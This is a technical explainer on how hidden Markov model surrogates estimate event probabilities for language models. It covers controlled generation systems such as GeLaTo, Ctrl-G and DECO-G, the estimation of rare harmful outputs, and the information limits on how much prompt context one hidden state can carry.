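# How well hidden Markov surrogates of language models follow the prompt

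## How can a simple model estimate what a language model will say?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, it draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which every earlier token can directly influence the next prediction.

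The prompt is the text someone gives the model before it starts to write. The generated prefix is the part of the answer the model has already written. Together they form the context, and the continuation is the text that comes after the context.

Finding the probability of one particular continuation is easy: run the model over it and multiply the next-token probabilities. Trouble starts with events. An event is a whole set of continuations, for instance all those that contain a certain slur, and its probability is a sum with one term for every continuation in the set:

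p(event | context) = Σ p(continuation | context), over all continuations in the event

GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of the research on this question still uses, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^150 possible continuations of 32 tokens. There is no obvious way to group the terms in a sum over these continuations. Each next-token probability depends on all the text before it, so two continuations that differ in their first token share none of the later computation. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, note that for models of this kind such sums are often provably hard even to approximate.

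Safety is one reason to want the sum anyway. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still comply once in ten thousand tries, and a popular model gets far more tries than that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) repeatedly sampled answers to 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful queries, and found at least one harmful answer for significantly more of the requests than the model's usual behaviour would suggest.

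The natural first method is to sample many answers from the model and count how often the event occurs. This works for common events, but estimating an event of probability p with a typical error of 10% takes about 100/p samples, or a hundred billion for a one-in-a-billion event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9 out of reach of naive sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced the problem of estimating such rare events to the language-model literature in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied a slightly different version, in which the inputs were drawn at random and the model always produced its most likely token.

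Another way is to use a surrogate, a second, simpler model that researchers train to imitate the language model's output distribution. They choose a structure for it that lets them compute the huge sum exactly in reasonable time, and they call a model that allows such exact computation tractable. The result is exact for the surrogate but approximate for the language model, and its accuracy depends on how closely the surrogate imitates the language model.

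The idea grew out of controlled generation, the effort to make a language model obey a condition on its whole output, such as "use these three words". Bayes' rule shows what that takes:

p(next token | context, event) ∝ p(next token | context) · p(event | context, next token)

The language model supplies the first factor, and the second is the intractable sum again. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, computed this sum for a hidden Markov model that they had trained to imitate GPT-2 Large. Their method, GeLaTo, handled keyword conditions. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Extended GeLaTo to a much wider class of conditions and to a model with 7 billion parameters, and called the result Ctrl-G. Estimating the chance of a harmful continuation uses only the second factor.

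### Hidden Markov models

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, explain the model with an exercise by the computer scientist Jason Eisner. Someone finds an old diary that lists how many ice creams its author ate each day, and tries to work out from it which days were hot and which were cold. The diary is visible and the weather is hidden. A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes such a situation with three sets of numbers:

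- Initial probabilities: the first day is hot with probability 0.8 and cold with 0.2.
- Transition probabilities: another hot day follows a hot one with probability 0.6, and a cold day is as likely to turn hot as to stay cold.
- Emission probabilities: on a hot day the author eats one, two or three ice creams with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and on a cold day with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

Two assumptions hold the model together. Today's weather depends only on yesterday's weather, and today's ice creams depend only on today's weather.

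For text, the token at each position takes the place of the ice creams, and the hidden state is a number from 1 to h. Nobody assigns these states a meaning in advance. After training, one state may favour the tokens that follow a preposition and another those of a sports report, or it may be hard to say what a state stands for. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the hidden states and x₁, x₂ and so on the tokens, the model gives states and tokens together the probability

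q(z₁) · q(x₁ | z₁) · q(z₂ | z₁) · q(x₂ | z₂) · q(z₃ | z₂) · q(x₃ | z₃) · …

and the probability of the text alone is the sum of this product over all sequences of states. (Here q always stands for the surrogate and p for the language model. The transformer also has internal vectors, which some papers call hidden states. They are a different thing, and the word for them here is activations.)

These models are simple in structure but can be large. An HMM with h states and a vocabulary of V tokens has h² transition probabilities and h·V emission probabilities. The largest one in the Ctrl-G experiments has 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters, more than a quarter as many as the language model it approximates.

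Such a model can estimate from the diary how likely each day was to be hot. Suppose the diary records three ice creams on the first day and one on the second. For a hot first day, the initial probability times the emission probability is 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.32. For a cold first day, it is 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02. Dividing 0.32 by the total of the two gives a 94% chance that the first day was hot. For the second day to be hot, the weather must have stayed hot or turned hot, and the author must then have eaten one ice cream, which gives (0.32 · 0.6 + 0.02 · 0.5) · 0.2 = 0.0404. The same calculation for a cold second day gives (0.32 · 0.4 + 0.02 · 0.5) · 0.5 = 0.069. Dividing 0.0404 by the new total gives a 37% chance that the second day was hot.

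The forward algorithm computes the belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. For each new token, it spreads the old belief through the transition probabilities, multiplies the result for each state by that state's emission probability for the token, and divides by the total. With h hidden states, a text of T tokens has h^T possible state sequences, but the algorithm needs only about h² multiplications per token because it carries forward only one number per state.

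### The two-factor formula

The belief covers the text so far. For the chance of an event in the continuation, write z for the current hidden state and split the event's probability according to which state the HMM is in:

q(event | context) = Σ_z q(z | context) · q(event | z, context)

So far this is ordinary probability theory and would be true of any model with a hidden variable. Now the HMM's assumptions come in. Later states depend on earlier ones only through z, and later tokens depend only on later states. Once z is fixed, the context adds nothing about the continuation, so it can go from the second factor:

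q(event | context) = Σ_z q(z | context) · q(event | z)

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the formula in this form and bases its method on it. The first factor is the belief, and the second is the backward value, the probability of the event if the HMM is now in state z.

The context enters only through the first factor, the belief, so anything the surrogate captures about a particular prompt has to be there. If a request for a lullaby and a request for an insult produce the same belief in the HMM, it will give both the same probability for every event in the continuation, however differently the transformer would answer them. The second factor can also be wrong, but an error there affects all contexts.

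The separation is also what makes the method cheap. Backward values do not depend on the context, so one computation serves every prompt. The computation runs from the end of the continuation towards its beginning. Take the event that a certain word, for simplicity a single token, occurs at least once in the next k tokens, and call its backward value b_k(z). With no tokens left the word cannot occur, so b₀(z) = 0 for every state. For longer stretches,

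b_k(z) = Σ_z′ q(z′ | z) · [ q(word | z′) + (1 − q(word | z′)) · b_{k−1}(z′) ]

The HMM moves to some next state z′, where it either emits the word immediately or emits something else and has k − 1 tokens left in which the word can still appear. Each value depends only on the values for a stretch one token shorter. The textbook backward algorithm applies the same recursion to a narrower event, in which the continuation matches one exact text.

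### A worked example

Suppose an HMM has two states, A and B, where A might stand for polite text and B for abusive text. From one token to the next, the HMM stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches to the other with probability 0.1. It emits a forbidden word with probability 0.001 in A and 0.2 in B. How likely is the word to appear within the next two tokens?

Start with a single token. From A, the HMM stays in A with probability 0.9 or moves to B with probability 0.1, and then emits:

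b₁(A) = 0.9 · 0.001 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.0209

b₁(B) = 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.001 = 0.1801

Even from A, nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a switch to B. For two tokens, put these values into the recursion:

b₂(A) = 0.9 · (0.001 + 0.999 · 0.0209) + 0.1 · (0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1801) ≈ 0.054

b₂(B) = 0.9 · (0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1801) + 0.1 · (0.001 + 0.999 · 0.0209) ≈ 0.312

With only two steps, we can check the first result by listing all the paths. From A, the next two states can be AA, AB, BA or BB, with probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.09. The probabilities that the word occurs at least once on these paths are about 0.002, 0.201, 0.201 and 0.36. Multiplying each path's probability by the word's probability on that path and adding the results gives 0.054 again. For 32 tokens there would be over four billion paths, but the recursion would need only 32 rounds of the same small calculation.

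The other factor is the belief about the current hidden state. If the belief is split evenly between A and B, the surrogate's estimate is 0.5 · 0.054 + 0.5 · 0.312, or about 0.183. Suppose the next token is a courteous one that A emits with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.01. The forward algorithm then raises the belief in A to five sixths, and the chance of the forbidden word within the following two tokens falls to 0.097. A second token with the same emission probabilities lowers it to 0.069. The two backward values, 0.054 and 0.312, stay the same throughout.

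The estimate is a weighted average of 0.054 and 0.312, so no context can take it outside that range. With a prompt to repeat the forbidden word, the true probability might be nearly 1, but this surrogate's estimate could not exceed 0.312. More states with more varied backward values would widen the range, but the estimate would still be an average of those values. The starting state also matters less as the stretch gets longer. Over ten tokens, the probabilities are about 0.40 from A and 0.71 from B, which differ by less than a factor of two, while over a single token they differ by a factor of almost nine.

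### How to specify an event

A single forbidden word is a very simple event. For the method to be useful in safety work, the harm event, meaning the set of continuations that someone counts as harmful, must be expressed in a form the surrogate can sum over. Two forms are common.

The first is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine that checks token by token whether a text satisfies a condition. It has a finite set of states, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and token, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The text satisfies the condition if the machine ends in an accepting state. The introductory example in the Ctrl-G paper is a DFA with three states that checks whether the phrase "gets cold" appears. The machine stays in the first state until it reads "gets", which moves it to the second. If the next token is "cold", it moves to the third state,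 which is accepting, and stays there. Another "gets" keeps it in the second state, and any other token returns it to the first.

The backward recursion then runs over pairs of an HMM state z and an automaton state s:

b(z, s) = Σ_z′ q(z′ | z) · Σ_x q(x | z′) · b(z′, s after reading x)

After the last token, the value is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of arrows in the automaton, and with the square of the number of hidden states. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that this works because an automaton has the same mathematical structure as an HMM, so multiplying the two gives a single, larger HMM. If the event concerns the whole answer and the model has already written part of it, the automaton's current state also carries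 some information about that part, but only how far it has got towards the event, such as whether the last token was "gets".

Automata are easy to build for lists of phrases. A phrase of n tokens needs a number of states proportional to n, and standard constructions combine automata by "and", "or" and "not". Zhang and colleagues mention avoiding bad words as one use of Ctrl-G. But a DFA has no memory beyond its current state, so it cannot check brackets nested to any depth, as in program code. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) extends the exact computation to automata with a stack, which can check such brackets. Its method takes polynomial time, whereas unfolding the stack into an ordinary DFA takes exponential time.

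Many search patterns can be written compactly as a nondeterministic automaton, in which one token may lead to several states at once, but the equivalent DFA can be exponentially larger. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, point out that counting exactly how many texts such an automaton accepts is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. They replace the exact sum with a randomised estimate of bounded error.

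For harm the bigger difficulty is that people usually mean something about content, and content is not a list of strings. The other common form of event is a partial answer to this. Weng and colleagues give every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and score a text by the product of its tokens' weights. They fit the weights to the ratings of an existing classifier, for example one for toxicity, so that the product approximates the probability that the text is harmless. The expected product over all continuations of k tokens again has a backward recursion:

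W_k(z) = Σ_z′ q(z′ | z) · W_{k−1}(z′) · Σ_x q(x | z′) · weight(x), with W₀(z) = 1

Forbidding a word is the special case where that word has weight 0 and all others have weight 1. The expected product is then the probability that the word never occurs. For two tokens in the example above, this probability is 0.946 from A and 0.688 from B.

A product ignores word order, so a threat and a harmless sentence made of the same tokens get the same score. Weng and colleagues found that real attributes fit the product form to varying degrees. Their method still detoxified GPT-2 Large better than several methods that use neural classifiers, which suggests that word choice is a good indicator of toxicity. It is probably a weaker indicator of attributes such as whether a text gives instructions for making a weapon, since each word in such a text can be harmless on its own.

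### Fitting the surrogate to the language model

The remaining step is to find transition and emission probabilities that make the HMM resemble the language model. The usual method is distillation, which involves sampling many texts from the language model and choosing the HMM parameters that make those texts most probable (maximum likelihood).

There is a good reason for the choice. A standard measure of how far a distribution q is from a distribution p is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the two over texts drawn from p:

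KL(p ‖ q) = average of log p(text) − average of log q(text)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The first average depends only on the language model, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second average, which maximum likelihood does with enough samples. Zhang and colleagues give this argument for GeLaTo. They fitted an HMM with 4,096 states by expectation-maximisation, the classical training method for HMMs, which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the forward and backward algorithms to estimate how often the current model would have used each transition and emission on the samples. The second resets the probabilities to match those counts. As the fit to GPT-2 Large improved during training, so did the quality of the text that GeLaTo produced.

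The averages are taken over texts that the language model tends to write, so rare events barely affect them. If a harmful event has a true probability of one in a million and the surrogate puts it at one in a hundred million, the error may add only about 0.000004 to the KL divergence (with natural logarithms), which is too little to detect in training. A surrogate can therefore fit very well on average and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the event it was built to measure. The averages also depend on which texts are sampled, and in most of this work the language model wrote those texts without a task prompt.

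Controlled generation can work even when the HMM's probabilities are fairly inaccurate. If a candidate token would make a required keyword impossible, the HMM gives the keyword's appearance a probability of exactly zero, however crude its other probabilities are. The product in Bayes' rule is then zero, and the token is ruled out. GeLaTo and Ctrl-G both satisfied the constraint in 100% of cases on CommonGen, a benchmark in which models must write a sentence containing several given words, but those scores are not evidence that the probabilities were accurate. Estimating how likely a harmful continuation is requires an accurate probability for the prompt at hand.

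## What goes wrong when the surrogate is fitted without the prompt?

The prompt can be left out during training, during use, or both. An HMM trained on texts that the language model wrote without being given a task is an unconditional surrogate. Training on such texts distorts the backward values, which all prompts share. An HMM that updates its belief only on the generated prefix is a prefix-only surrogate. Its belief starts every answer from the same initial probabilities, whatever the user asked.

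### Five training recipes

GeLaTo and Ctrl-G established the usual way to fit these HMMs, and later work varies it. Dang and colleagues follow the Ctrl-G pipeline for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model tuned to follow instructions. Maene and Van den Broeck, in *Tractable Constrained Generation with LL(1) Grammars*, use HMMs to help a small Google model write valid chemical formulas. For their system DECO-G, described in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) changed the training text because they considered the usual text wrong for instruction-tuned models.

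| System | Language model | Text the HMM learned from | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLaTo | GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on the benchmark's sentences | 200,000 fresh samples of 32 tokens in each of 40 training rounds | 4,096 |
| Ctrl-G for story editing | TÜLU 2 7B, fine-tuned to continue stories | 5 million samples under one fixed instruction | 32,768 |
| Dang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2 million samples | up to 16,384 |
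| Maene and Van den Broeck | Gemma 4 E2B | 90,000 continuations for each of three classes of molecule | 512 |
| DECO-G | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B | over 1 million answers to 1,000 instructions | 4,096 |

The basic version of GeLaTo uses no prompt, so fitting the HMM without one loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large for one pass over the reference sentences of CommonGen, the keyword benchmark, leaving out the keywords. They then trained the HMM on samples from the fine-tuned model. The language model also starts without a prompt when the system generates a sentence, so the HMM was trained on the same kind of short everyday sentences it has to predict.

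Ctrl-G's story editor is a less obvious case. Zhang and colleagues describe their general method as training the HMM on samples drawn unconditionally. For the 7B system, however, they fine-tuned TÜLU 2, an instruction-tuned relative of Llama 2, on 3,000 examples that each combined the instruction "Continue the given text:" with the opening of a story. They used the same prompt to draw the 5 million samples. The instruction is the same in training and use, so the HMM's parameters can absorb its effect and the HMM does not need it as input. Only the opening varies between stories.

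The HMM does seem to use that opening. The Ctrl-G formula conditions the HMM on all the tokens so far. In the example in the *Ctrl-G* code repository, the language model receives a start marker followed by "on a fine sunny", and the component that contains the HMM receives the same words as a separate argument, without the marker. The example does not show the calculation, but the separate argument would be hard to explain if the HMM did not use it. So this system is not strictly prefix-only, because its HMM skips the fixed instruction but uses the part of the prompt that matters.

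The story editor also shows what a well-matched HMM can do. One task was to insert a passage between a given opening and a given ending. The language model received only the instruction and the opening. The ending was part of the event, so only the HMM could steer the story towards it. With no further constraints, human raters gave these insertions 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.79 for GPT-4 and 2.68 for TÜLU 2 without an HMM. The raters judged coherence, which does not require accurate probabilities, but an HMM that did not capture how stories continue could hardly have guided the text sensibly into the ending.

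Maene and Van den Broeck go furthest in matching the training text to the task. They fit a separate HMM for each class of molecule, so the parameters encode the class and the HMM doesn't need to get it from the prompt. With only 512 states, their system balanced validity and variety nearly as well as rejection sampling, which is exact because it draws outputs from the language model until one is valid. This is encouraging for applications with one fixed prompt, such as a chatbot's standing instructions, where fitting a new HMM is practical. Dang and colleagues needed about 2 GPU-hours to sample their 2 million texts and at most 3 more to train on them.

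This approach doesn't work for prompts that users make up as they go, and it is of limited help with rare events. With 90,000 samples, one can estimate the probability of any event more common than about one in a thousand by counting, to within the usual 10%. An HMM fitted to those samples is therefore useful only for rarer events, but it has few or no examples of them to learn from.

### When the prompt already contains the constraint

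Zhang and colleagues justify GeLaTo's formula with an assumption about independence. Call the constraint α, for example that the sentence must contain "snow". Let β be an imaginary second condition, that the text is good enough to have come from the language model. An HMM on its own writes poor text, but they assume that the HMM restricted to good text would behave much like the language model. They want text that satisfies both conditions, and Bayes' rule gives

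q(next token | text so far, α, β) ∝ q(α | text so far, next token, β) · q(next token | text so far, β)

By assumption, the last factor is roughly the language model's own prediction. The factor before it is a problem, because nobody can write β down in a form that an HMM could use. So they make what they call the key independence assumption: once the text up to and including the next token is known, α and β are independent. That allows them to remove β from the factor, and the familiar product remains:

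q(α | text so far, next token) · p(next token | text so far)

In other words, knowing that a text is good by the language model's standards must tell us nothing more about whether "snow" will appear. Zhang and colleagues argue that this roughly holds if the language model has no information about the keywords. Requiring "snow" then changes the sentence's topic but not its fluency.

The assumption fails when the prompt states the constraint. In the supervised setting, GPT-2 Large was fine-tuned on lines such as "car snow drive = a car drove through snow", so that it learned to use the words before the equals sign. Given such a prompt, a typical text from this model contains the keywords. Knowing β therefore tells us a great deal about α, but the formula discards that information.

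In an invented example, a language model gives two next tokens equal probability. Because of the prompt, "snow" will appear later with probability 0.98 after the first token and 0.90 after the second. Correctly conditioning on "snow" appearing barely changes the choice, giving the first token a probability of 52%. An HMM fitted without the prompt might estimate the two chances of "snow" at 0.10 and 0.01. Multiplying the language model's probabilities by these estimates and renormalizing gives the first token 91%. The HMM's factor therefore strongly favors the first token, even though the language model would very likely write "snow" after either one.

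For this setting Zhang and colleagues replace the product with a weighted geometric mean of the two models' predictions:

q(next token | text so far, α)^w · p(next token | text so far)^(1−w)

They treat the HMM and the language model as two classifiers for the same task with different biases. If each one's logits (log-probabilities up to a constant) equal the true logits plus Gaussian noise, the most likely true logits are a weighted average of the two, which amounts to a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. They chose an HMM weight of w = 0.3 by cross-validation, so the language model has the larger weight.

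In the example, if the HMM also assigns the two tokens equal probability before the constraint is applied, the factor of ten in favor of the better token shrinks to 10^0.3, or about two. The better token then gets 67%, which is still too much but far less than 91%. A token that makes the constraint impossible to satisfy still has a probability of zero, so the output is still guaranteed to satisfy the constraint.

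The mean worked well on CommonGen. GeLaTo's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference sentences, was 34.1 on the test set in the supervised setting and 29.0 in the unsupervised one. On the validation set, it beat the earlier methods for any w between 0.1 and 0.8. Its success across this range is another sign that good scores on this benchmark do not require accurate probabilities.

Taking the mean, however, only helps with generating text. It blends two predictions of the next token, which dampens a bad signal, but the HMM still estimates the event's probability at 0.10 when the true value is 0.98. This matters for estimates of harm, which usually resemble the supervised setting. When a person asks a model for insults, the prompt contains the content of the harm event, and the language model's answer depends heavily on that content, whether it complies or refuses.

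### An HMM that learned from small talk

Sampling without a prompt suits GPT-2, which simply produces text. An instruction-tuned model is trained to respond to requests, and Deng and colleagues observe that without one it often produces phrases like "Is there something I can help you with?" An HMM fitted to many such samples poorly represents how the model solves problems.

DECO-G is meant for answers that must follow a format. Usually the prompt describes both the task and the format, and there is some evidence that the format instructions make models worse at the task. DECO-G gives the language model only the task and leaves the format to an automaton and an HMM, combined as in Ctrl-G. One test used GSM8k, a set of school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The answer had to contain the phrase "The final answer is", followed by the number.

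Llama 3.1 8B got 82.3% of the problems right with only a prompt containing format instructions. Its accuracy fell to 61.6% with Ctrl-G and rose to 85.2% with DECO-G. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to Ctrl-G forcing the required phrase too early, which cut off the reasoning. In one problem, a lottery ticket has a 20% chance of winning, a second ticket is three times as likely to win, and the question is how likely both are to win. With Ctrl-G, the model's whole answer was "The final answer is 0.36". With DECO-G, it worked through the steps and correctly answered 12%.

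Bayes' rule suggests that an HMM can do this by underestimating the chance that an event will happen later, which steers the model into making it happen now. Treat the phrase as a single token, and suppose that the language model gives it a probability of 0.0001 at the very start of an answer, since it normally reasons first. Each possible first token is weighted by its probability under the language model times the HMM's estimate of the chance that the answer will then contain the phrase. That chance is 1 if the phrase is written immediately, but an HMM trained on small talk might put the chance of it appearing later at one in a million. The phrase then gets a weight of 0.0001 · 1 and all other tokens together get about 1 · 0.000001, so the odds are a hundred to one in favour of writing the phrase immediately. If the HMM put the later chance at one half, the odds would be five thousand to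 one in favour of reasoning first.

The same underestimated probabilities would directly cause errors in an estimate of harm. For example, a chat model almost never writes instructions for making a weapon unless asked. An unconditional surrogate would therefore tend to give such instructions far too low a probability when the prompt asks for them.

Ctrl-G did little or no damage on GSM8k with two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. DECO-G improved on prompting with both, from 83.6% to 88.6% and from 90.5% to 91.7% respectively. The HMMs for Qwen were not necessarily better. Deng and colleagues measured the next-token distributions on 100 GSM8k answers and found those of the Qwen models much more concentrated on a few tokens than Llama's. At its normal strength, the HMM's factor was too weak to steer the Qwen models, and so probably also too weak to do them much damage. In DECO-G,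 Deng and colleagues therefore squared the factor for both models.

The harm also depends on which event is required. A number from the question does little harm if it appears early, but an early final answer replaces the reasoning. In an earlier experiment on school maths problems, Zhang and colleagues took 293 questions on which TÜLU 2 7B had failed to use all the numbers given. They used Ctrl-G to require those numbers in the reasoning and took a majority vote over 16 answers. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points to 28.3%.

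### Training on answers to instructions

DECO-G's remedy is instruction-aware distillation. Deng and colleagues took 1,000 instructions from Natural-Instructions, a large collection of written tasks, and had each language model produce over a million answers to them. They then trained the HMM on those answers in the usual way. They left the instructions out of the training text because people wrote them, so they carry no information about the language model's distribution. Sampling took 56 GPU-hours and training took one.

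The resulting HMM is no longer unconditional, since every text it learned from was an answer to some task, but it has learned the average over all those tasks. At the start of an answer it cannot tell a maths problem from a request for a summary, and it can only infer the task as the generated prefix makes it apparent. An average over tasks is apparently good enough for the phrase "The final answer is". The effect of averaging on the probability of a rare event for one particular prompt is calculated later.

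Deng and colleagues also tested event argument extraction, in which a model reads a news text and names, say, the attacker, the target and the place of an attack. The answer follows a template with a short gap for each role. The scores are F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds:

| Model | Measure | Prompting alone | Ctrl-G | DECO-G |
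|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | finding the right words | 36.8 | 39.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | also giving them the right role | 27.3 | 27.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | finding the right words | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | also giving them the right role | 25.5 | 24.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | finding the right words | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | also giving them the right role | 24.6 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

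DECO-G beats Ctrl-G in every row, but by at most 1.4 points, and Ctrl-G beats plain prompting in four of the six rows. DECO-G and Ctrl-G were also close on a third task, rating summaries. A badly trained HMM seems to do little harm when the model must start the template immediately, with no long reasoning for the HMM to cut short.

The main remaining evidence for the new training text is the 23.6-point gap on GSM8k with Llama, but the experiment does not isolate the text's effect, because DECO-G differs from Ctrl-G in several other ways. To save time, DECO-G uses only the 200 most probable hidden states when it predicts the next token. Deng and colleagues compared results with and without this shortcut and found that it kept over 98% of the performance, so it cannot explain an improvement. Neither can the strength of the HMM's factor, which for Llama was the same as in Ctrl-G.

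The automata are harder to rule out as a cause of premature answers. DECO-G builds them from fixed phrases and from gaps that have minimum and maximum lengths. A minimum length for the gap before the final phrase would prevent a premature answer, whatever the HMM had learned. The only requirement given for the GSM8k test is that the phrase appear, which suggests that there was no such minimum. By elimination, the training text is the most likely cause. But no ablation changes only the training text, although that would require just one more HMM of equal size.

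The gain over plain prompting is even weaker evidence. Only 96.3% of Llama's answers to the ordinary prompt followed the format, compared with 100% with DECO-G. If answers in the wrong format count as wrong, the formatting failures alone could account for the whole gain from 82.3% to 85.2%.

Suitable training text does not guarantee good guidance either. Dang and colleagues tested their method on Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries. They held out 500 questions for testing and distilled the HMM from the rest, so it had learned from the right task. During generation, however, the HMM starts from its initial probabilities and follows only the query, not the question. With one attempt per question, HMM guidance produced correct queries 56.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% for simply forbidding tokens that break the query language's grammar.

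The order reversed when each method generated several candidates side by side and used the language model's probabilities to choose which to keep. With eight candidates, HMM guidance reached 69.1% and the simple method 67.2%, but a version of the guided method without the HMM reached 69.0%. Differences of two or three points on 500 questions may be due to chance, so the safest reading is that this HMM contributed very little. A correct query depends on the names in the particular database, and an HMM that does not use the prompt cannot predict them.

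Deng and colleagues tested the DECO-G HMM with the full prompt including its chat markers, with the same prompt as plain text, and with no prompt. The results were almost identical, so they report the scores for the empty input. They give no figures for the comparison, and the test involved a phrase that every answer must contain, whose probability depends little on the question. An HMM trained differently might also do better, since this one was trained only on answers and could not learn how an instruction leads to its answer. Other researchers avoid the problem by setting the HMM's belief from the transformer's activations. But even an HMM trained on prompts and answers together would have to carry all its information about the earlier text in a single hidden state.

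## How much context can one hidden state carry?

An HMM with 4,096 hidden states can pass at most 12 bits from the context to the continuation. This limit follows from the model's structure, so neither more training nor a better way of computing the belief can raise it.

The bits here are units of entropy, which measures uncertainty. The entropy H(X) of a random quantity X is the average of −log₂ p(x) over its values, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among 4,096 options has 12 bits, since 2^12 = 4,096. The mutual information between X and Y is the average drop in the entropy of one when someone learns the other:

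I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Suppose half of all prompts ask for an answer in English and half for one in French, and the model always answers in the requested language. The prompt and the answer then share 1 bit of information through the language alone.

### Three steps to the limit

Write C for the context, Z for the current hidden state and Y for the continuation. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove the limit for an HMM with h states as follows:

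1. I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; Z). Once Z is fixed, C and Y are independent, so the continuation can reveal no more about the context than the state does. This is a case of the data processing inequality.
2. I(C; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | C) ≤ H(Z), because entropy is never negative.
3. H(Z) ≤ log₂ h, because entropy is greatest when all h states are equally likely.

The largest Ctrl-G model has 32,768 hidden states, so one state can carry at most 15 bits of context. Yidou-Weng and colleagues built an HMM with 152,100 states for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that describes images. A state in that HMM can carry at most about 17 bits.

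The limit holds even though the belief, a list of h probabilities, can be different for every context and so could distinguish far more than 4,096 of them. This is because the HMM generates the continuation from a single state drawn from that belief. The proof assumes nothing about where the belief came from, so the limit also applies to a prompt-initialised surrogate, whose belief comes from the transformer's activations.

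A good transformer asked to repeat a random six-digit number does so nearly every time. In the HMM, each state has a total probability of at most 1 to divide among the million possible numbers, so the total across 4,096 states is at most 4,096. Averaged over the million prompts, the right number therefore gets a probability of at most 4,096 / 1,000,000, or about 0.4%, whatever belief over states each prompt produces. With 152,100 states, the limit is about 15%.

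The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the language model's continuations share I bits with its contexts, then

average KL(p ‖ q) ≥ I − log₂ h

The surrogate's probability for a continuation is a weighted average of the probabilities from its h states, so it is at most their sum, which is h times their unweighted average. The unweighted average ignores the context, so its average divergence from the language model is at least I. The factor h can reduce this by at most log₂ h, so the surrogate's average divergence is at least I − log₂ h. In the example, I is about 20 bits and this lower bound is about 8 bits, which corresponds to a factor of about 240 in the probability of the right number.

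Two states would be enough to represent the probability of a single harm event, one with a backward value of 0 and one with a backward value of 1, because a weighted average of the two can take any value in between. But that model would amount to a classifier for one event and would need training on examples of that event. A surrogate is attractive because it can answer questions nobody had in mind during training, and for that the same states must also encode grammar, topic and style.

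### How much of the limit a trained HMM uses

Step 2 of the proof drops H(Z | C), the uncertainty about the state that remains after the HMM has read the context. This term can be large in practice. If all 4,096 states are equally common overall, but the HMM's belief after a typical context is spread evenly over 400 of them, the state carries only 12 − 8.6 = 3.4 bits about the context.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, trained very large HMMs on ordinary text and found that they could drop up to 90% of the hidden states while the model was reading without a significant loss in log-likelihood. This suggests that a tenth of the states hold nearly all of the belief's probability at any one time. The result doesn't show how evenly the probability is spread among those states, and other texts may need a different tenth.

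In an example from Yidou-Weng and colleagues, an HMM carries far less context than its limit allows. They fitted the HMM to GPT-2 Large and gave it the words "they fired the coach after just one". Most readers would expect "season" or "game" next. Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make both much less likely, but the HMM's prediction barely changed. Distinguishing the two words takes only one bit, and the replaced word was only four tokens before the predicted one.

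### Forgetting over distance

The limit applies at every distance, but an HMM usually also loses information with each token. Return to the HMM with states A and B, which stays in its current state with probability 0.9. If the belief in A is now b, then one token later, before the HMM has seen that token, it is

0.9 · b + 0.1 · (1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8 · b

If two prompts lead to different beliefs, each unobserved token therefore multiplies the difference by 0.8, leaving 11% of it after 10 tokens and 0.1% after 30. This affects the surrogate's predictions of any event in the continuation, because the surrogate has to average over all the tokens in between. For example, the prompt has almost no effect on the surrogate's probability that the thirtieth word will be a particular word.

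The number 0.8 is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities (the largest is always 1). Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, prove that this eigenvalue sets the rate at which the mutual information between two tokens shrinks exponentially at large distances, in any HMM in which every state can eventually reach every other and the states do not follow a fixed cycle. The mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of the difference in belief. In the example, the current state shares 0.53 bits with the next state but only 0.008 bits with the state ten tokens later.

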